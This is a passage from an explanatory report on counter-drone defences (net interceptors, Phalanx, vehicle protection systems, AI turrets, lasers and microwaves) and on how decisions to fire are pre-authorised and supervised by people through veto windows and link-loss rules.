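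|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation with exact target position | 4.1 m/s on average | 24 per 100 seconds | 0.16 m |
| Simulation with lidar detection | 2.7 m/s on average | 230 in about 11 minutes | 0.73 m |
| Real flight | 3 m/s | 11 | 0.88 m |
| Real flight | 5 m/s | 3 | 1.03 m |

In the simulations, the researchers counted a pass as successful whenever the target's centre went through a circle with a radius of 2 metres. That circle has an area of 12.6 square metres, about twice that of the actual net, so a successful pass was not necessarily a capture. In the real flights at 5 metres per second, the average distance from the centre was slightly more than half the net's shorter side, so some of these passes might have missed the mesh. The researchers also caught the target with a real net in separate flights, but they don't give a success rate for those.

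In the simulation with lidar detection, the lidar found the target in only 47 per cent of its scans. Whenever the interceptor lost the track, it stopped and rotated on the spot until it found the target again. In two seconds, an FPV drone flying at 30 metres per second would cover 60 metres.

The Prague interceptor was a clear advance. At an international robotics competition in 2020, only four teams intercepted a moving target, although the organisers had told them beforehand what it would look like and how it would fly. The Prague interceptor relied on fewer assumptions and flew the whole pursuit by itself. But its fastest real target flew at 18 kilometres per hour, slower than small drones usually fly.

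Stretching a net between several drones also enlarges the catching area. In an indoor test at Sandia National Laboratories in the United States, four drones, each carrying one corner of a net, trapped a flying target and lowered it to the ground. NATO's Science for Peace and Security Programme then funded further work. In *Multi-robot System for Autonomous Cooperative Counter-UAS Missions*, Barisic, Ball and colleagues describe and field-test a broader team of robots that includes a ground vehicle.

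The drones carrying the net have to hold their positions precisely, or the net sags or pulls them together. *Learning Agile Intruder Interception using Differentiable Quadrotor Dynamics* (2026) criticises an earlier design of this kind because it needed high-precision satellite positioning and an outside system to track the target. An attacker could therefore disable the net by jamming satellite navigation.

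### DroneHunter and the European projects

According to Fortem, DroneHunter catches small drones in its tethered net and tows them away. For larger and faster drones, the company offers a net with a small parachute, which slows the target and brings it down. The interceptor then doesn't have to carry the drone's weight, but it can't control where the drone lands.

The description of these capabilities comes from the maker. The trouble with net captures in the Eglin exercise is a reason not to treat them as routine. A human orders each capture, at least in the version linked to the U.S. Army's command software.

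In the MIDRAS project, which began in 2017, researchers at the University of Würzburg in Germany stretched a net between two drones that took off automatically within seconds, according to the German science news service idw. Their newer interceptor is a single drone that unrolls its net during the approach, according to the university.

Electronics360's *German interceptor robot nets suspicious drones mid-air* (2025) describes a new aircraft that detects an object with lidar, then uses a camera and image-recognition software to check that it is a drone and not a bird. The developers want to keep the captured drone as intact as possible so that investigators can trace its owner. iHLS's *New Counter-Drone Tech Captures, Not Destroys* describes a system that pursues and captures drones by itself once staff activate it. The camera check can't establish whether a drone has permission to be there,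 so the person who activates the interceptor has to determine that first.

A team at TU Wien, a technical university in Vienna, is developing NoctuaNet2. The system uses radar and several kinds of camera on the ground to predict an intruding drone's path, and a fast interceptor, built on the team's experience in autonomous drone racing, entangles the drone in a light net. TU Wien's *Successful first demo*, the team's own account, reports that in its first demonstration the system carried out several autonomous interception manoeuvres in strong wind and rain, but gives neither the target's speed nor the number of captures. The project has since advanced in a German competition and secured €200,000, according to TU Wien Informatics' *NoctuaNet2 secures €200,000 and advances in Anti-Drone Response Challenge* (2026).

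The competition's rules leave less room for people than any of the systems above. SPRIND, the German government's agency for breakthrough innovation, asked for a fully autonomous system that detects, classifies and neutralises small drones "without weapons, external communication, or human intervention", according to UAS Vision's *Germany Launches Autonomous, Non-Kinetic C-UAS Challenge*. The agency wanted reversible measures such as capture, redirection or blocking. A German police project, IDAS-PRO, instead gave its users a situation display and help with their decisions, as shown at a demonstration described in Fraunhofer FKIE's *"IDAS-PRO" research project* (2025).

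### Does a net make mistakes less harmful?

SPRIND's combination makes sense if a mistaken capture does much less harm than a mistaken shot. In the simplest case, it does. A hobbyist who strays into a closed area may get the drone back with broken propellers, and nobody has fired bullets that could hit someone beyond it. The lower cost also changes how sure a defender needs to be before engaging. (Whether the law treats a net as a lethal weapon is a separate question.)

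Let *C* be the harm from engaging a harmless object, *B* the harm that stopping a real attacker prevents, and *s* the chance that the engagement succeeds. Engaging is better than doing nothing if the probability that the object is hostile exceeds:

C ÷ (C + s × B)

Suppose that stopping an attacker prevents 100 units of harm, a mistaken shot causes 10 and a mistaken capture causes 1. If a gun succeeds 80 per cent of the time, the defender should fire only when the object is more than 11 per cent likely to be hostile. For a net that succeeds 65 per cent of the time, the threshold is 1.5 per cent. At the imaginary airport where 9 per cent of alarms were correct, these figures would justify an automatic net but not an automatic gun.

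The numbers are invented, and each of the assumptions behind them can fail.

A 1-kilogram drone that falls 50 metres hits the ground with up to 490 joules of energy, though air resistance reduces this. European Union rules for one class of light drone use 80 joules as a limit on the energy transferred to a person's head. A drone caught in a net without a tether or parachute can therefore kill someone in a crowd. A parachute that slows the fall to 5 metres per second cuts the energy to 12.5 joules, but it needs enough height to open. Towing the netted drone away prevents the fall as long as the tether holds. A drone shot down by a gun also falls, so the safety benefit of using a plain net instead is mainly that it avoids stray bullets.

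A captured drone may still explode, either because its fuse is damaged or because its pilot triggers it. If the interceptor tows it over a crowd, the capture may endanger people who were not at risk before. This is a serious objection to using nets against armed drones, but it has little bearing on drones caught by mistake, because a stray camera drone carries no explosive. The exception is a defender's own armed drone, which could leave a live warhead hanging above friendly troops if it were caught by mistake.

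The Chinese and Prague experiments used slow targets, moving at 3 to 5 metres per second. If a net succeeds only 5 per cent of the time against a fast FPV drone, the threshold in the example rises from 1.5 to 17 per cent, higher than for the gun. It rises because trying the net brings little benefit, not because mistakes do more harm. Relying on the net could also leave too little time to use another weapon.

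The case for automatic nets is weaker than it first appears. A slow or hovering drone usually leaves time for a person to look at it, so automation gains little. The attacks that leave no time come from fast drones, and there is the least evidence that these nets can stop those. Automation may still be justified when many slow drones arrive together and one operator can't check them all.

Nets and the interceptors that carry them can endanger crewed aircraft. A mesh that jams a drone's propellers could also foul a helicopter's tail rotor. If a light aircraft hit the 16-kilogram Prague interceptor at 60 metres per second, the collision would have 16 times the energy of one with a 1-kilogram drone at the same speed. Even an interceptor chasing the right target is a hazard, because the chase may lead it across a flight path.

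Such accidents would be rare, but a few could do more harm than all the minor mistakes combined. Suppose that one mistaken engagement in a hundred involves a crewed aircraft and causes 1,000 units of harm, while the others still cause 1. The average harm per mistake rises to 11 units, and the threshold for the 65-per-cent net rises to about 14 per cent. The automatic net at the airport is no longer justified. To justify it again, the defender would have to keep the interceptor away from aircraft routes and block any launch against a track that is large, identifies itself as an aircraft or matches a flight plan.

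## Guns, vehicle protection systems and beams that fire automatically

Automatic defensive fire is much older than the small attack drone. Bell Laboratories and a laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology invented the first automatic air defence system, the Mark 56, during the Second World War, according to *Mapping the development of autonomy in weapon systems* (2017), a survey by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI). SIPRI counted at least 89 countries with automatic air defences and found that the basic method had not changed. A radar tracks the target, and a computer ranks the threats and aims the weapon. In some systems, the computer can also fire.

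### The Phalanx gun

Phalanx is a 20-millimetre gun with six rotating barrels, mounted together with its own radars. Warships carry it as a last defence against anti-ship missiles. The American navy first installed it in 1980, on the aircraft carrier Coral Sea, according to the U.S. Navy's *MK 15* (2021). It fires at missiles and aircraft at 4,500 rounds a minute and holds 1,550 rounds, so it runs out after about 21 seconds of continuous fire.

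Its effective range is roughly 1,500 metres, which a missile flying at 300 metres per second covers in five seconds. *Close-in Weapons Systems* (Kunstmann, 2025) explains that the Navy wanted it to respond faster than a human could.

The shells leave the gun at about 1,100 metres per second and need at least 1.4 seconds to travel 1,500 metres. The missile flies about 400 metres in that time, so the gun has to aim at where the missile will be. A computer can calculate this from the missile's track, but wind, a worn barrel or a slightly crooked mount can still send the shells off target. An error of 0.002 radians, about a tenth of a degree, moves them 3 metres off at 1,500 metres.

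Phalanx corrects aiming errors by tracking its own shells on radar as well as the target. The computer measures the angle between the two and turns the gun to close it, then measures again while the gun keeps firing. Engineers call this closed-loop spotting. It removes a steady error whatever the cause, but it can't redirect shells already in flight if the target swerves.

In automatic mode, a close-in weapon system searches for targets, decides which are threats, fires at them and checks whether it has destroyed them, according to *Close-In Weapon System Radar*, a U.S. Navy training text. The operator is "on the loop" in this mode, able to break off the engagement with a manual override but not required to approve each target. In manual mode, the operator is "in the loop" because the computer displays "recommend fire" and the operator fires the gun.

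The crew makes its more important choices before an attack. It decides when to switch on automatic mode and can adjust the range of target speeds that the gun will engage. The computer also checks whether the object is approaching and whether its path leads to the ship. Guns of this kind seldom have equipment for identifying friendly aircraft, as SIPRI notes, so they have to rely mostly on speed and course to identify targets.

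Setting a minimum speed for automatic fire works well against missiles, because hardly anything harmless flies straight at a warship at 300 metres per second. It works much less well against drones, because a Shahed at 56 metres per second is about as fast as a cruising helicopter, and many FPV drones are slower. A crew that lowers the minimum speed far enough to include them also exposes helicopters and light aircraft to automatic fire.

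A drone flying at 30 metres per second takes 50 seconds to cover the Phalanx gun's effective range. According to *Last line of defense*, by the manufacturer RTX, the current version has an infrared camera and control stations where operators can identify a target by eye before engaging it.

The land version of Phalanx began in 2004, when the head of the U.S. Army asked for better protection against mortars and rockets in Iraq. The Army connected a ground-based Phalanx to radars that detect incoming rounds and work out where they came from, according to NavWeaps' *Description for Phalanx*. Ordinary shells that missed would have landed on the base or the town around it, so the land version uses shells that explode in the air if they hit nothing. The fragments still fall, but they do less damage than whole shells would.

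A gun's speed helps only when the gun is working, and NavWeaps cites Navy records from the late 1990s that put Phalanx's availability at between 72 and 81 per cent.

### Stopping a rocket beside a tank

A tank crew has even less time to react than a ship's crew. An active protection system uses sensors on the vehicle to detect an incoming rocket or missile, calculates its path and fires a charge to destroy or deflect it. SIPRI identified 17 models, the oldest dating from 1978, and all of them can carry out this sequence without human approval.

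The best-known vehicle protection system is Trophy, made by the Israeli company Rafael. According to Lappin's *Rafael announces Trophy APS upgrade to counter higher threats*, it has four radar antennas around the turret and two rotating launchers, and Israel's Merkava Mk 4 tanks have used it since 2011.

The system's reaction time determines how close an attacker can be and still fail. Congressional Research Service's *Army and Marine Corps Active Protection System (APS) Efforts* gives these figures, originally from the Congressional Budget Office:

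| Reaction time of the system | Closest launch of an anti-tank missile it can stop | Closest launch of an RPG-7 rocket it can stop |
|---|---|---|
| 300 milliseconds | 400 m | 30–100 m |
| 0.5 milliseconds | Within 10 m | Within 10 m |

A German system from Rheinmetall reacts in less than a millisecond, according to SIPRI.

A human cannot approve the shot at these speeds. A rocket that averages 200 metres per second from 60 metres away hits the tank after 300 milliseconds. If the crew were as quick as the racing pilots whom Pfeiffer and Scaramuzza recorded, moving a hand would take 220 of those milliseconds, leaving only 80 to notice the rocket and judge it.

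The crew controls a vehicle protection system such as Trophy mainly by switching it on or off. When Trophy is mounted on an uncrewed vehicle, it reportedly shuts down if the link to the remote operator fails, which keeps a person nominally in charge but leaves the vehicle unprotected.

Most vehicle protection systems fire explosive charges, which can endanger soldiers walking beside the tank. The Congressional Research Service warns that crews may have to turn the systems off near their own infantry or among civilians. Tanks often need infantry around them in towns, where an attacker with a rocket can also get closest.

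Israel's combat record suggests that the systems work. Missiles hit about 50 Merkava tanks in Lebanon in 2006 and penetrated about 20. In Gaza in 2014, after Trophy had entered service, no Israeli tank was confirmed lost. The enemy, the terrain and Israeli tactics also differed, so the improvement can't all be attributed to Trophy. American tests in 2022 give more direct evidence. Trophy intercepted most of the threats fired at an Abrams tank, while Iron Fist, a rival system from Elbit, still had deficiencies on the Bradley fighting vehicle, according to *Active Protection System (APS) for Abrams and Bradley*, a report by the Pentagon's test office, DOT&E.

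### Turning vehicle protection against drones

In October 2024 Rafael presented a version of Trophy that defends against attacks from above, according to The War Zone's *Trophy Armored Vehicle Protection System Gains New Ability To Defeat Drones*. A company representative said in January 2025 that tests the previous year had shown Trophy could intercept drones, Calibre Defence's *IAV 2025* (2025) reports. The change needed only a few software updates and minimal new hardware, a Rafael official said in Globes' *Rafael adapts Trophy tank protection system for aerial threats* (2025). Israel's defence ministry had urgently asked for the same protection on Iron Fist, according to Shephard's *Armed drone protection to be added to Iron Fist and Trophy*.

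An FPV drone at 30 metres per second takes one second to cover the last 30 metres, so a system built for rockets is fast enough to stop it. Identification is harder, as it is for Phalanx. Birds and friendly drones never reach the speed of a rocket, but they fly at the speed of an FPV. If the tank's own scout drone returns to land on the roof, its path may look exactly like an attack. Egozi reports in *AI Supercharges Rafael’s TROPHY Active Protection System* that Rafael has since added AI to help Trophy classify threats and respond faster, particularly to attacks from above. The article is enthusiastic but gives no error rates.

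During an assault reported in August 2026, a Russian T-72B3A tank fitted with the Arena-M system intercepted several Ukrainian FPV drones, and the Ukrainians had to use more of them to exhaust its charges, according to 24 Канал's *Російський танк навчили відбивати FPV* (2026). Novinky's *Rusko vylepšilo protidronovou obranu tanků, na průlom to nestačilo* (2026) reports that they eventually destroyed one tank of this type.

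Russia is working to raise the number of interceptor charges from 12 to 36, according to Militarnyi's *Russia Working to Increase Number of Interceptor Munitions in Arena-M*. Even if every charge stopped a drone, a 37th drone would get through, and 37 drones at an assumed $500 each would cost $18,500, far less than a tank. The larger supply would still help, because attackers would need many more pilots and drones in one place, and the tank would have more time to reach cover.

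### Gun turrets and the button

A turret can automate the aiming and still leave the decision to fire to a person. This can work well because a bullet reaches the drone much sooner than an interceptor does. When the parked command vehicle's radar detected a drone at 500 metres, the drone was 6.7 seconds from the meeting point, too close for the interceptor. A bullet that averages 600 metres per second gets there in half a second, which leaves 6.2 seconds for tracking, aiming and approval. If tracking and aiming take three seconds, the operator has about three seconds to approve the shot.

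Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine deploys AI-powered turret that can shoot down FPVs* describes a Ukrainian turret that detects an FPV drone, follows it and calculates its path. A human remains in the loop, but the operator's only job is to confirm the strike by pressing a button. RBC-Ukraine's *Ukraine tests AI-powered turret to shoot down Russian drones* attributes the same description of the operator's role to Fedorov. Soldiers of the K-2 Brigade recorded the turret's first use in combat, and more than ten front-line units have it.

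Accounts differ on whether Sky Sentinel, a larger Ukrainian turret with a heavy machine gun, needs human approval to fire. Its developers said in 2025 that it needs only radar data and then detects, tracks and fires "all on its own", according to Militarnyi's *Sky Sentinel*. ITC.ua, a Ukrainian technology site, reports that a human must authorise it to fire, to reduce the risk of error. Both accounts can be true if the turret can fire by itself but its users require approval.

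Sky Sentinel has a range of up to 1,500 metres, and its makers say it can hit targets flying at up to 800 kilometres per hour. A target at that speed would cross the whole range in less than seven seconds, while a Shahed at 200 kilometres per hour would take 27 seconds. If an operator took three seconds to approve, the gun would still have some time to fire at the faster target, but probably not at a second one right behind it.

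By October 2026 Ukraine had installed 12 automated turrets that combine cameras with AI-controlled machine guns, according to CNA's *Ukraine says using AI robot guns to shoot down new Russian drones* (2026). Defense Express' *Ukraine's Automated Turrets Using AI Have Shot Down russian Geran-5 Jet-Powered Drones* reports that they have shot down Geran-5 jet drones. In NV's *How Ukrainian AI-guided robotic turrets down Russian jet drones with shrapnel clouds* (2026), Anatoliy Khrapchynskyi, a reserve air force officer, said that turrets near Kyiv put a cloud of shrapnel in front of the drone on its final approach. A cloud allows a larger aiming error than a single bullet.

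It is unclear whether a person approves each shot from the turrets near Kyiv. UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine’s New AI-Powered Turret—Sky Sentinel—Is Already Shooting Down Russia’s Fastest Drones* credits Sky Sentinel with downing jet drones, so the approval that ITC.ua describes may apply to them. It is also unclear whether a person approves each shot from Khyzhak, a remotely controlled machine gun that Ukraine has mounted on a helicopter to hunt Shaheds. UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine Puts AI-Guided Machine-Gun Turret on Helicopter to Hunt Russian Shaheds* describes AI that helps with tracking and accuracy, which is evidence of automatic aiming but not of automatic firing.

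The best-known automated turrets outside Ukraine are older. South Korea and Israel developed three models between 2006 and 2010, mainly to guard borders against people, according to SIPRI. These turrets can detect and track a person automatically, and might also be able to fire automatically.

A Sky Sentinel turret costs $150,000, but it has a short range and is sensitive to bad weather, according to the U.S. Army's *Sky Sentinel* (2026). With a range of 1,500 metres, each turret covers about 7 square kilometres. Protecting all of Kyiv, which covers roughly 840 square kilometres, would take at least 120 turrets, at a cost of $18 million. Twelve would protect at most a tenth of the city, so they are better suited to guarding a power station or a known approach route.

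### Lasers have to stay on target

A laser weapon heats one spot on a drone until an important part fails. The light arrives almost instantly, so the weapon doesn't have to aim ahead of the drone, but it must hold the beam on the same spot for a period called the dwell time.

If a 100-kilowatt laser delivers half its power to a spot 10 centimetres across, and the drone's skin absorbs a fifth of what arrives, the spot takes in 10 kilowatts. Melting through 2 millimetres of aluminium over that area takes about 41 kilojoules, so the beam must stay on the spot for about 4 seconds. Many drones have plastic or foam skins, which fail sooner. Haze that blocks half the beam doubles the time, and a spot twice as wide takes four times as long.

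Those seconds reduce the time available for a decision. If the FPV is detected at 500 metres and the laser must disable it by 300 metres, only 2.6 seconds remain for tracking and approval, less than half of what the gun leaves. But an operator who notices a mistake during the first second of firing can switch off the beam, perhaps before it has done serious damage, whereas a bullet can't be recalled.

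Israel's air force received its first Iron Beam laser at the end of December 2025, after tests in which the system intercepted rockets, mortar rounds and drones, according to Breaking Defense (2025). SlashGear's *'Changes The Rules': Israel's Iron Beam Laser Deployed For The First Time* reports that the laser is in the 100-kilowatt class, and Janes reports that more are in production.

An interim version of Iron Beam shot down Hezbollah drones in October 2024, according to The War Zone's *Israel's Iron Beam Laser Air Defense System Has Downed Enemy Drones*. A column in Israel National News dates Iron Beam's first use in war to February 2026, against Iranian drones and missiles, but probably means the finished system. According to the column, a burst costs about $3, the range is about 10 kilometres, and heavy rain, dust or fog can defeat the beam.

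The U.S. Army has tested a 50-kilowatt laser and reports success against various drones, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Army's Maneuver Short-Range Air Defense (M-SHORAD) System* (2026). With half the power, the dwell time in the example would be about 8 seconds.

A laser can engage only one target at a time. Drones flying at 30 metres per second cover 1,500 metres in 50 seconds. If the laser must heat each drone for 4 seconds and needs another second to move to the next, it can stop ten in that time, and an eleventh would reach its target. The War Zone also notes that lasers can fire only a limited number of shots in succession.

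### Microwaves stop many drones at once

A high-power microwave weapon sends a pulse of radio energy that disrupts or damages a drone's electronics. It doesn't depend on the drone's radio link, so an autonomous drone or one on a fibre-optic cable may also be vulnerable. The energy spreads out as it travels, so a drone twice as far away receives a quarter as much. Shielding can reduce the effect further.

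The American company Epirus demonstrated its Leonidas system at Camp Atterbury in Indiana on 26 August 2025. Epirus (2025) reports that the system disabled all 61 drones in five scenarios, including 49 with a single pulse. The laser in the example, at five seconds per drone, would need about four minutes to stop 49 drones.

The demonstration is good evidence that one pulse can stop a swarm, but its perfect score is weak evidence of how often the weapon would work in combat or against shielded drones. A single pulse hit 49 of the drones under the same conditions, so they count as one trial, and the other 12 flew in only four scenarios. The company also organised the demonstration itself, for an invited audience.

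According to NextGenDefense, Leonidas can take down any drone within a 60-degree arc, which would include the defender's own. At a distance of 500 metres, the arc is 500 metres wide, so a friendly interceptor in the middle, flying at 40 metres per second, would need about six seconds to get out. The operator may have to either wait for it to leave or fire and lose it.

Epirus showed that its Leonidas beam can also be selective. According to New Atlas, an audience member picked one of two drones, and Leonidas disabled that one first. It also dropped another drone into a chosen safe zone. But picking out one of two drones is much easier than sparing ten interceptors in the middle of a swarm, and a beam narrow enough to spare them would stop fewer attackers with each pulse.

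### How the methods compare

The table includes nets and interceptor drones for comparison. The costs exclude the weapon itself, and the costs for the two guns are rough estimates.

| Method | Reaction time | Range | Cost per shot | Targets at once | Where a miss or stray shot ends up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phalanx | Seconds | About 1.5 km | About $3,000 for 100 rounds | 1 | In the sea; on land, shells explode in the air |
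| Vehicle protection system | Under 0.001 to 0.3 seconds | Tens of metres at most | Not known | 1 per launcher | Blast and fragments near the vehicle |
| Machine-gun turret | Seconds, including approval | Up to 1.5 km | Perhaps a few hundred dollars | 1 | Bullets may land kilometres away |
| Laser | Seconds of heating | About 10 km | About $3 | 1 | The beam continues and can harm eyes or sensors |
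| Microwave | One pulse after aiming | Not known | Mainly electricity | 49 in one test | Friendly drones and other electronics in the beam |
| Shoulder-fired net | 2 seconds of flight to 100 m | About 100 m | Not known | 1 | The net and canister fall nearby |
| Sting interceptor drone | Seconds to minutes of flight | About 20 km | $2,100 | 1 | It can try again, or may crash with its explosive |

A laser's low cost per shot makes up for its purchase price only if the defender fires it often enough and the weather permits. The turret costs more per shot but is cheap enough to buy in large numbers.

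The last column may matter more than the price to a defender who wants the weapon to fire by itself. Phalanx at sea usually has empty water behind its target, but a turret in a city has apartment blocks, so a burst that misses can kill someone even if the decision to fire was correct. A supervisor can reduce that risk before an attack by blocking the directions in which the gun would fire low over houses, but drones can then approach from those directions without being shot at.

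## How the decision to fire is handed to the machine

A supervisor who bars a gun from firing low over houses has made part of the decision to fire before any drone appears. Armies can also have a person make the rest of the decision in advance, which is called pre-authorisation. A commander sets limits on what the system may engage, where, when and with which weapons, and software applies those limits to each track as it arrives.

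A commander who decides in advance, while planning the night's defence, can take an hour over it, ask which friendly flights are due and consult a lawyer. But the commander approves a kind of target without seeing the actual object, so the quality of the decision depends on how well the commander predicts what will fly through the area.

### What a commander sets in advance

Suppose a base expects drone attacks at night. Its commander might set these limits (the values are invented):

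| Limit | Example | What it is meant to spare | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target class | Uncrewed aircraft under 25 kg | Crewed aircraft | The classifier may mislabel one |
| Area | Within 2 km of the runway | Traffic further away | A hobby drone may drift in |
| Height | Below 150 m | Aircraft passing overhead | Helicopters descend through it to land |
| Speed | 10–60 m/s | Jets and hovering camera drones | An attacker may slow down or hover |
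| Time | 22:00–05:00 | Daytime flights | A friendly drone may return late |
| Weapons | Nets and interceptor drones, but no guns to the west | A village west of the base | Attackers from the west face a weaker defence |
| Standing order | Engage only tracks identified as hostile | Unidentified aircraft | An attacker may stay unidentified for too long |

A track must meet every limit before the system may engage it, but several limits can fail to rule out the wrong aircraft at the same time. A helicopter coming in to land at night, 100 metres up and at 40 metres per second, meets the limits on area, height, speed and time, so only its classification and identification protect it.

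The American joint manual on air and missile defence, *JP 3-01*, lists three standing orders, called weapons control statuses. Under "weapons free", a unit may engage anything it has not positively identified as friendly. Under "weapons tight", the normal status, it may fire only at targets it has identified as hostile. Under "weapons hold", it may fire only in self-defence or when a higher authority orders it to. If a raid produces 12 tracks identified as hostile, 3 as friendly and 5 unknown, the unit may engage 17 of them under "weapons free" and 12 under "weapons tight".

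The self-defence exception to "weapons hold", the strictest firing status, is awkward to automate. A soldier can usually recognise an attack on his own position, but software needs a rule, such as treating any track that will reach the vehicle within eight seconds as an attack. The person who writes that rule decides when the software may fire despite weapons hold.

Commanders can apply different statuses to different weapons and areas at the same time, so a net could be "free" in an area where a gun is "tight". American forces generally announce changes by voice and chat message, not over the data links that carry tracks. Under this practice, someone would have to enter each change into an automatic system by hand, and the system would keep applying the old status until they did.

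Short permissions are also safer for friendly aircraft. Suppose unannounced friendly aircraft enter the zone at random, on average once every 50 hours. A seven-hour permission has a 13 per cent chance of covering at least one visit, while a three-minute permission has a 0.1 per cent chance. But somebody has to be awake to renew short permissions, and *JP 3-01* warns that crews cannot stay at high alert indefinitely.

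Who may set the limits depends on the danger. Where no air war is under way, the authority to engage may stay with the air defence commander for a whole theatre. If fighting is close, it can pass to regional and sector commanders. The U.S. Army's air defence manual, *FM 3-01* (2020), extends it further down, to the leaders of individual Avenger teams, who operate short-range missiles from a vehicle. Commanders who delegate this authority remain accountable for what their subordinates decide, and the same should presumably hold when they delegate to software.

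The U.S. Air Force's *Point Defense of Air Bases* (2025), which is an advisory paper and not doctrine, describes a base defence zone that extends only as far as the base's short-range weapons can reach. The zone has set procedures for entry, exit and identification, so friendly pilots know where they might come under fire and how to avoid it. That knowledge would be even more useful if the weapons fired automatically, because a pilot targeted by mistake could not correct the software by radio.

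Recent US guidance for bases has widened two of the limits. According to Unmanned Airspace, commanders can now act beyond the fence line, and unauthorised surveillance of a designated facility now counts as a threat. The Department of Defense's *Fact Sheet C UAS Policy in the US Homeland* gives commanders 60 days to issue procedures for their installations. Neither change by itself permits automatic fire, but a commander who did automate a defence could use it over a larger area and against a broader class of target.

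### The loop, step by step

Once the limits are in place, the system repeats a short cycle, several times a second. Real software is far more complicated, but the logic of a system with a human on the loop might look like this:

```
while the permission is in force:
    update all tracks and rank them by urgency

    for each track not barred, awaiting a veto or under fire:
        if it breaks a limit, or a needed reading is missing:
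            hold fire and alert the operator
        else if a permitted weapon can reach it in time:
            assign that weapon and open a veto window
        else:
            alert the operator

    for each track with an open veto window:
        if the operator aborts, or the track now breaks a limit:
            release the weapon and bar the track
        else if the window has run out:
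            fire

    for each target already fired at:
        if it is still flying, return it to the list
```

Some of these steps fail safe, meaning that a fault leads to no shot. When the permission expires, the loop stops. If the radar can't measure a track's height, the system holds fire, but only because this version treats a missing reading as a breach of the height limit. If a programmer left out that rule, the system could fire at objects of unknown height.

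A wrong reading is more dangerous than a missing one. If the radar places a light aircraft at 140 metres when it is at 300, the track passes the height check, and repeating the check with the same radar won't reveal the mistake.

If the veto window runs out without a veto, the system fires, whether the operator studied the track and agreed, was looking at another track, or had left the room. A frozen screen that prevents a veto has the same effect. The window is meant to give a person control, but it does not fail safe, because a human or technical failure during it leads to a shot.

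Even a successful veto may not last, because the system attaches it to a track rather than to the physical object. If the radar loses a friendly drone behind a building and picks it up again under a new track number, the drone may go back on the target list with no record of the abort. The operator then has to notice the drone and stop the engagement a second time.

What counts as "safe" also depends on who is at risk. Holding fire is safe for a hobbyist whose drone has strayed over the fence, but not for soldiers under attack by a drone.

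### When the link is lost

In the loop above, if the link between the operator and the weapon is lost, no abort arrives and the system fires when the window runs out, just as it would if the operator had consented.

A designer can fix this by allowing the system to fire only if the operator's console has confirmed within the last second that it is displaying the track. Cutting the link then stops the firing, but this also means an attacker can switch off the defence by jamming the link just before the raid arrives.

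A compromise is to give the system a second, narrower permission for use when the link is down. The system might engage only tracks identified as hostile within 500 metres, and only with nets. The commander would have to write this permission before the attack, because nobody can send it once the link is down. According to Inside Unmanned Systems, the Pentagon's counter-drone handbook similarly recommends delegating decision authority in advance and rehearsing procedures for a degraded network.

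Backup links make the problem rarer. *FM 3-01* tells units to plan a primary, an alternate, a contingency and an emergency method of communication, and warns that the backups must not depend on the primary. Two radios that share one antenna would not meet this condition. If the operator sits near the launcher, a buried cable may be the best protection.

A second link runs to the interceptor in flight. *JP 3-01* defines two orders for stopping a shot. "Cease engagement" ends the firing sequence but lets missiles already in the air continue. "Hold fire" is an emergency order that also requires units to stop missiles in flight if that is technically possible. The operator can therefore still use the veto after launch if the interceptor is recallable and its radio link is working, but cannot recall a bullet.

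The designer has to choose whether such an interceptor turns back or carries on, as the Merops Surveyor can. A jammer can defeat an interceptor that turns back, but if it carries on, jamming removes the last human check without stopping it. Turning back before the interceptor has locked on sacrifices little, because it would probably miss anyway. The choice is much harder after a lock, and it may reasonably differ between a front line and an airport.

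DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, has also tested teams of cooperating aircraft supervised by one mission commander. Its CODE programme included trials with communications offline and no GPS, according to *GURU* (2026), a paper on automating critical operations. These trials are evidence that aircraft can continue a mission when communications are lost, although the commander can't supervise them during that time.

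### DARPA's trial of 2021

DARPA had already tested nearly the whole loop against drones in its Mobile Force Protection programme, which was designed to protect moving convoys in populated areas, where explosive interceptors could endanger residents. After four years, DARPA demonstrated the result at Eglin Air Force Base (DARPA, *Mobile Force Protection Program Concludes with Successful Demonstration*, 2021).

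The system was mounted on a Humvee, a light military truck. A new radar detected and identified drones, and an automated "decision engine" paired each target with an interceptor. The system then launched the interceptor and guided it to a meeting point while the truck kept moving. The interceptor found the target with its own radar and fired strong, stringy streamers that tangled in the drone's propellers. The interceptor then flew back and landed, and a crew could rearm it in less than 20 minutes.

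The truck carried six launch tubes, according to The War Zone's *Drone Used High Power Microwaves To Knock Down Other Drones*. Each interceptor could attack several drones in one flight. The streamers worked on drones of up to 55 pounds (25 kilograms), but the motors of much larger drones could overpower the streamers. The team also tested a second interceptor that disabled drones with microwaves.

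DARPA announced that all this happened "without operator intervention". Gregory Avicola, who managed the programme, told Defense Daily that people could program rules of engagement into the system, which then assessed whether a contact was behaving threateningly. Operators did not choose which interceptor went after which target, but they held "override authority over the whole system". The human was therefore on the loop, and the programmed rules served as pre-authorisation.

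Avicola described the arrangement differently to The War Zone, saying that the decision engine made recommendations to the operator. A recommendation normally needs an answer, which would put the human in the loop. The two descriptions are compatible if the system went ahead when the operator did not respond, or if it could run in more than one mode. Once its own radar had acquired the target, the interceptor completed the engagement "fully autonomously".

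The demonstration is good evidence that a machine can do the sorting, pairing and guiding against several drones at once, though Avicola could not say how many drones the system had taken on. It provides almost no evidence about human supervision, because none of these accounts reports how long the operators had to object or whether they ever did.

### What systems do in 2025 and 2026

Several newer systems give the machine less authority than DARPA's truck had. Anvil, DroneHunter and Ukraine's small AI turret, for example, need an operator's order before they attack.

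Some developers deliberately leave the final decision to a human. *Reinforcement Learning for Decision-Level Interception Prioritization in Drone Swarm Defense* (2025) describes software that learns, by trial and error, which drone in a swarm to stop first. It leaves the flying to other software, so in principle it could work with many kinds of weapon. Its developers present it as decision support that gives a human operator a ranked list to approve or change in real time. This fits the limited role the Pentagon's handbook allows AI.

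Large raids add pressure to automate the decision to fire. In June 2026, the US Senate's Armed Services Committee asked the Air Force for a plan, by 31 March 2027, to develop autonomous or semi-autonomous air-to-air weapons against mass attacks by drones and cruise missiles, according to Καραϊωσηφίδης (2026), in *USAF*. The committee cited Iran's attack on Israel in April 2024, which involved about 300 drones and missiles. Much of its concern was the cost and limited supply of conventional interceptors, so the request is not simply a call to remove people from the decision. But "semi-autonomous" could mean that a person approves every target, and at 4 seconds each, one person would need 20 minutes to approve 300.

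### Twenty drones and one supervisor

The arithmetic becomes difficult with far fewer than 300. If all the veto windows open together, then:

targets reviewed = number of operators × (veto window ÷ time per check), with the part in brackets rounded down

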